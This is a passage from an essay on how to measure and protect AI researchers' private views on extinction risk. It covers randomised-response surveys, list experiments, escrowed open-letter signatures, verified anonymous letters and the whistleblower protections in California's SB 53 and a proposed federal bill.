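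In a later version that is easier to follow, each researcher privately rolls a die. On a 1 she says yes whatever she thinks, on a 6 she says no, and on any other number she tells the truth. Suppose 600 researchers take part and 240 say yes. About 100 of those 240 will have rolled a 1, which leaves about 140 honest yes answers. About 400 researchers will have rolled a 2, 3, 4 or 5 and answered honestly, so the estimate is 140 out of 400, or 35 percent.

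If researchers roll a die that can dictate either a yes or a no, worried and unworried people are both protected, because the die could have produced either answer. A simpler version, in which people toss a coin and say yes on tails but answer truthfully on heads, protects only those who say yes. A researcher who said no would certainly be unworried, which might be awkward on a safety team.

The protection is partial. If 35 percent of researchers are worried, someone who says yes in the die version has a 73 percent chance of being worried, and someone who says no has a 10 percent chance. Forcing more answers would protect people better but make the estimate less precise.

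| Method | Likely range with 1,000 people, if the estimate is 35% | What one person's answer reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous direct question | 32–38% | Her view, if the anonymity fails | She has to trust the organisers |
| Randomised response with a die | 30–40% | A strong hint | She may disobey the die |
| List experiment | 24–46% | Little, except at the highest and lowest counts | Needs very large groups |

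The die gives a more precise estimate for a small team. If all 100 members of the safety team answered this way, the standard error would be about 6 points instead of 18.

But the method depends on people following the instructions, and some will not say yes to an alarming statement just because they rolled a 1. If everyone in the example who rolled a 1 said no, the survey team would count 140 yeses and estimate that 10 percent of researchers were worried. AI researchers may understand the mathematics better than most respondents, but they may also work out how much a yes reveals about their views.

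Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, found surprisingly few uses of the method after half a century. Indirect questions can greatly change survey results when honest answers are dangerous. In Nigeria, according to Zhou (2019), fewer than 10 percent of civilians admitted to collaborating with militants when asked directly, but the estimate from an indirect method was 26 percent.

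### Naming a random half

The most direct test of preference falsification is to tell a random half of the participants that their names will appear. If 35 percent of the anonymous half and 20 percent of the named half say they are worried, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 4.4 points with 400 participants. A list experiment would need more than 1,000 participants to detect the same gap reliably.

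In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2021) ran such an experiment with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. He assured some that their answers to questions on topics such as Confederate statues and preferred pronouns would stay anonymous, and hinted to the others that fellow students might see their answers and names. The second group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to what students considered acceptable on campus. Moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals, so the students seemed to agree more than they did.

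Braghieri points out that people can misstate their views without misleading anyone. If every researcher publicly gave half her private estimate of extinction risk, a listener who knew this could double the figure. But if some halve their estimates and others double them, a public estimate of 10 percent might mean a private one of 20 or 5. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure* that public answers in the published version of Braghieri's study carried 30 to 50 percent less information than private ones. Braghieri also asked other students to predict the results. They guessed the average shift fairly well, but most didn't foresee that the students who shifted a lot would differ from the rest mainly in their political views.

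A team could also watch what researchers do. In an experiment that Fiorin describes, Americans could earn a bonus by authorising a donation to an anti-immigration group. They were less likely to accept if they expected the surveyor to see their choice, but this difference disappeared once they thought Donald Trump was popular. A team could offer researchers a similar bonus for authorising a donation to a campaign to slow AI, which would test what they want as well as what they believe. Because such a difference can disappear when people's sense of public opinion changes, timing matters. If the statements of 2023 freed researchers to speak, an experiment today might not find a gap that existed in 2022.

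The half of the researchers who answer anonymously must believe that no one can trace their answers to them. In a team of 20, a job title and a year of hiring may be enough to identify someone. An outside organisation could help by running the survey without asking for either detail and giving the employer only totals.

### Signing only if others do

A researcher who wants people to hear her view, and not just count it in a survey, still has to worry about speaking first. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) suggested letting victims of sexual harassment deposit complaints with a trusted intermediary, who forwards a complaint only if someone else has complained about the same person. A victim then doesn't risk being the only accuser. Investigators also have less reason to suspect that one accuser copied another, since neither knew about the other's complaint.

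Each researcher could privately tell an intermediary how many others must sign a public statement before her name may appear on it. In the stalled group of ten from the threshold model, the researchers need 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others. If they speak one by one, only the first speaks. With this escrow, the intermediary publishes the names of the largest group in which everybody's condition holds. Here that is all ten, because each would appear with nine others, which satisfies even the most reluctant.

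This works only if the right people take part. If the most reluctant researcher never hears about the escrow, each of the remaining nine still has eight others, which is enough for all of them. But if one of the two people who need only two others is missing, the person who needs nine has only eight and drops out. The person who needs eight then has only seven and drops out too, and so on until the first researcher again speaks alone.

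Ayres and Unkovic call deposits that never find a match "orphaned". In their simulation, nearly three-quarters of deposits were orphaned when two complaints were enough to release them, and 97 percent when three were needed. Those figures depend on guesses about how victims would behave, and a harasser in the simulation had at most four victims. An open letter can draw on thousands of people, but an organiser who refuses to publish with fewer than 500 names may still publish nothing.

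An escrow can reduce the number of people who speak, because some who would have spoken alone deposit their names and wait. In the simulation, the escrow raised the chance of an investigation from 27 to 31 percent when 10 percent of victims would otherwise have complained directly, but lowered it from 95 to 94 percent when 70 percent would have. An escrow for views on extinction risk would therefore be most useful where people are keeping quiet, and might be counterproductive among safety researchers who already post freely. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors go public alone at any time.

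Escrows for other purposes have had mixed results. One for Yale students in 2004 matched 856 couples who had secretly named each other. Another, which Nebraska offered to people in lawsuits, received 252 settlement offers and resolved one case.

An escrow can also put pressure on people who don't want to sign. If 46 names from a team of 50 are published together, everyone can work out who the other four are. An organiser who announces that 43 have signed puts similar pressure on the remaining seven. Organisers can avoid some of this pressure by keeping the count secret until publication and by not listing people's teams.

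A more even-handed escrow would accept any estimate of extinction risk and publish names and estimates together once enough people had joined. Joining would then not imply worry, and a researcher who put the risk at 0.1 percent would be named alongside as many others as one who put it at 50 percent.

### Anonymous but verified

In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, a letter that protected its signers in another way, although its subject was military AI. The US Department of War wanted AI companies to let it use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had refused, and the signers urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse as well.

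According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories wrote that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They wanted to create "shared understanding", which is close to what the Center for AI Safety meant by common knowledge.

More than 200 people had signed the open letter by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that when the total had passed 450, about half the signers were anonymous, almost 400 came from Google, and all were verified as current employees. Fortune (2026) reported that there were nearly 900 signers by 10 March, and that staff from the rival companies, acting in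 a personal capacity, had signed a court filing in support of Anthropic.

Anonymous signatures are much more useful when someone verifies the signers' identities, because an unchecked signature could come from anybody. Pranksters added false names to the pause letter in 2023. If readers trust the check, they learn how many colleagues agree without learning who they are. But they don't learn whether these include anyone they respect, and anonymity hides the famous names that can persuade others to sign.

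About half of these signers withheld their names, compared with nearly a quarter of those who signed the July letter on pacing AI. One likely reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter, whereas these signers were asking their own bosses to turn down a powerful customer. The letters also drew signers from different companies, so the difference may have other causes.

Like the other open letters, this one can't measure opinion, because people who disagreed had no way to say so.

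### What whistleblower laws protect

California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI systems, in September 2025. It protects staff whose work involves the risk of serious safety incidents if they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The AI must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

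Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such dangers inside the company, as the *Right to Warn* signers requested in 2024. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform its board every quarter. Employees in any job can also report violations of the law itself.

| What a person does | Does SB 53 protect them? |
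|---|---|
| An engineer tells the state attorney general that her company illegally concealed a safety incident | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe it |
| A safety researcher tells the attorney general that a model may escape control and kill hundreds of people | Yes, on the same condition |
| An outside contractor who tested the model makes the same report | Probably not |
| The safety researcher tells a podcast that she puts extinction at 20 percent | Probably not |
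| An engineer signs an open letter calling for a slowdown | Probably not |

It is unclear how many people count as safety staff. Tech Policy Press called the definition quite narrow, while LawAI thought it probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, though a court may have to decide. LawAI also noted that the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large AI company, but that employees can also sue for damages.

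The researcher on the podcast is talking to the public, but the law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. A probability of extinction is also usually a judgement about the whole field, not evidence of a specific danger from her employer's activities. And if she expects humanity to lose control gradually, through many systems and over many years, extinction may not count as a single incident, even though it would kill far more than 50 people.

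The same limits apply to exit agreements. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop safety staff from making protected reports, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The law would rule out a promise not to warn the attorney general, but apparently not a promise never to criticise the company in an interview.

Large developers are not allowed to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and LawAI points out that any employee can report such a statement to the authorities. An engineer could report her company for claiming to have run a safety test that never took place. She would find it much harder to report an executive who says he is "quite concerned" when he is privately terrified, because she would need good grounds to believe that his wording was materially misleading.

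U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The Act would forbid employers to punish people for reporting "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill, and says that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI company staff from coming forward. The bill was still with the Senate committee responsible for labour in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Its wording suggests that it is meant for people with a particular failure to report, rather than those who want to say how worried they are.

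Even a much broader law would leave some of the pressure in place. A court can compensate a researcher fired for speaking, but it can do little if her senior colleagues stop asking for her advice, which Neel Nanda feared more than dismissal.
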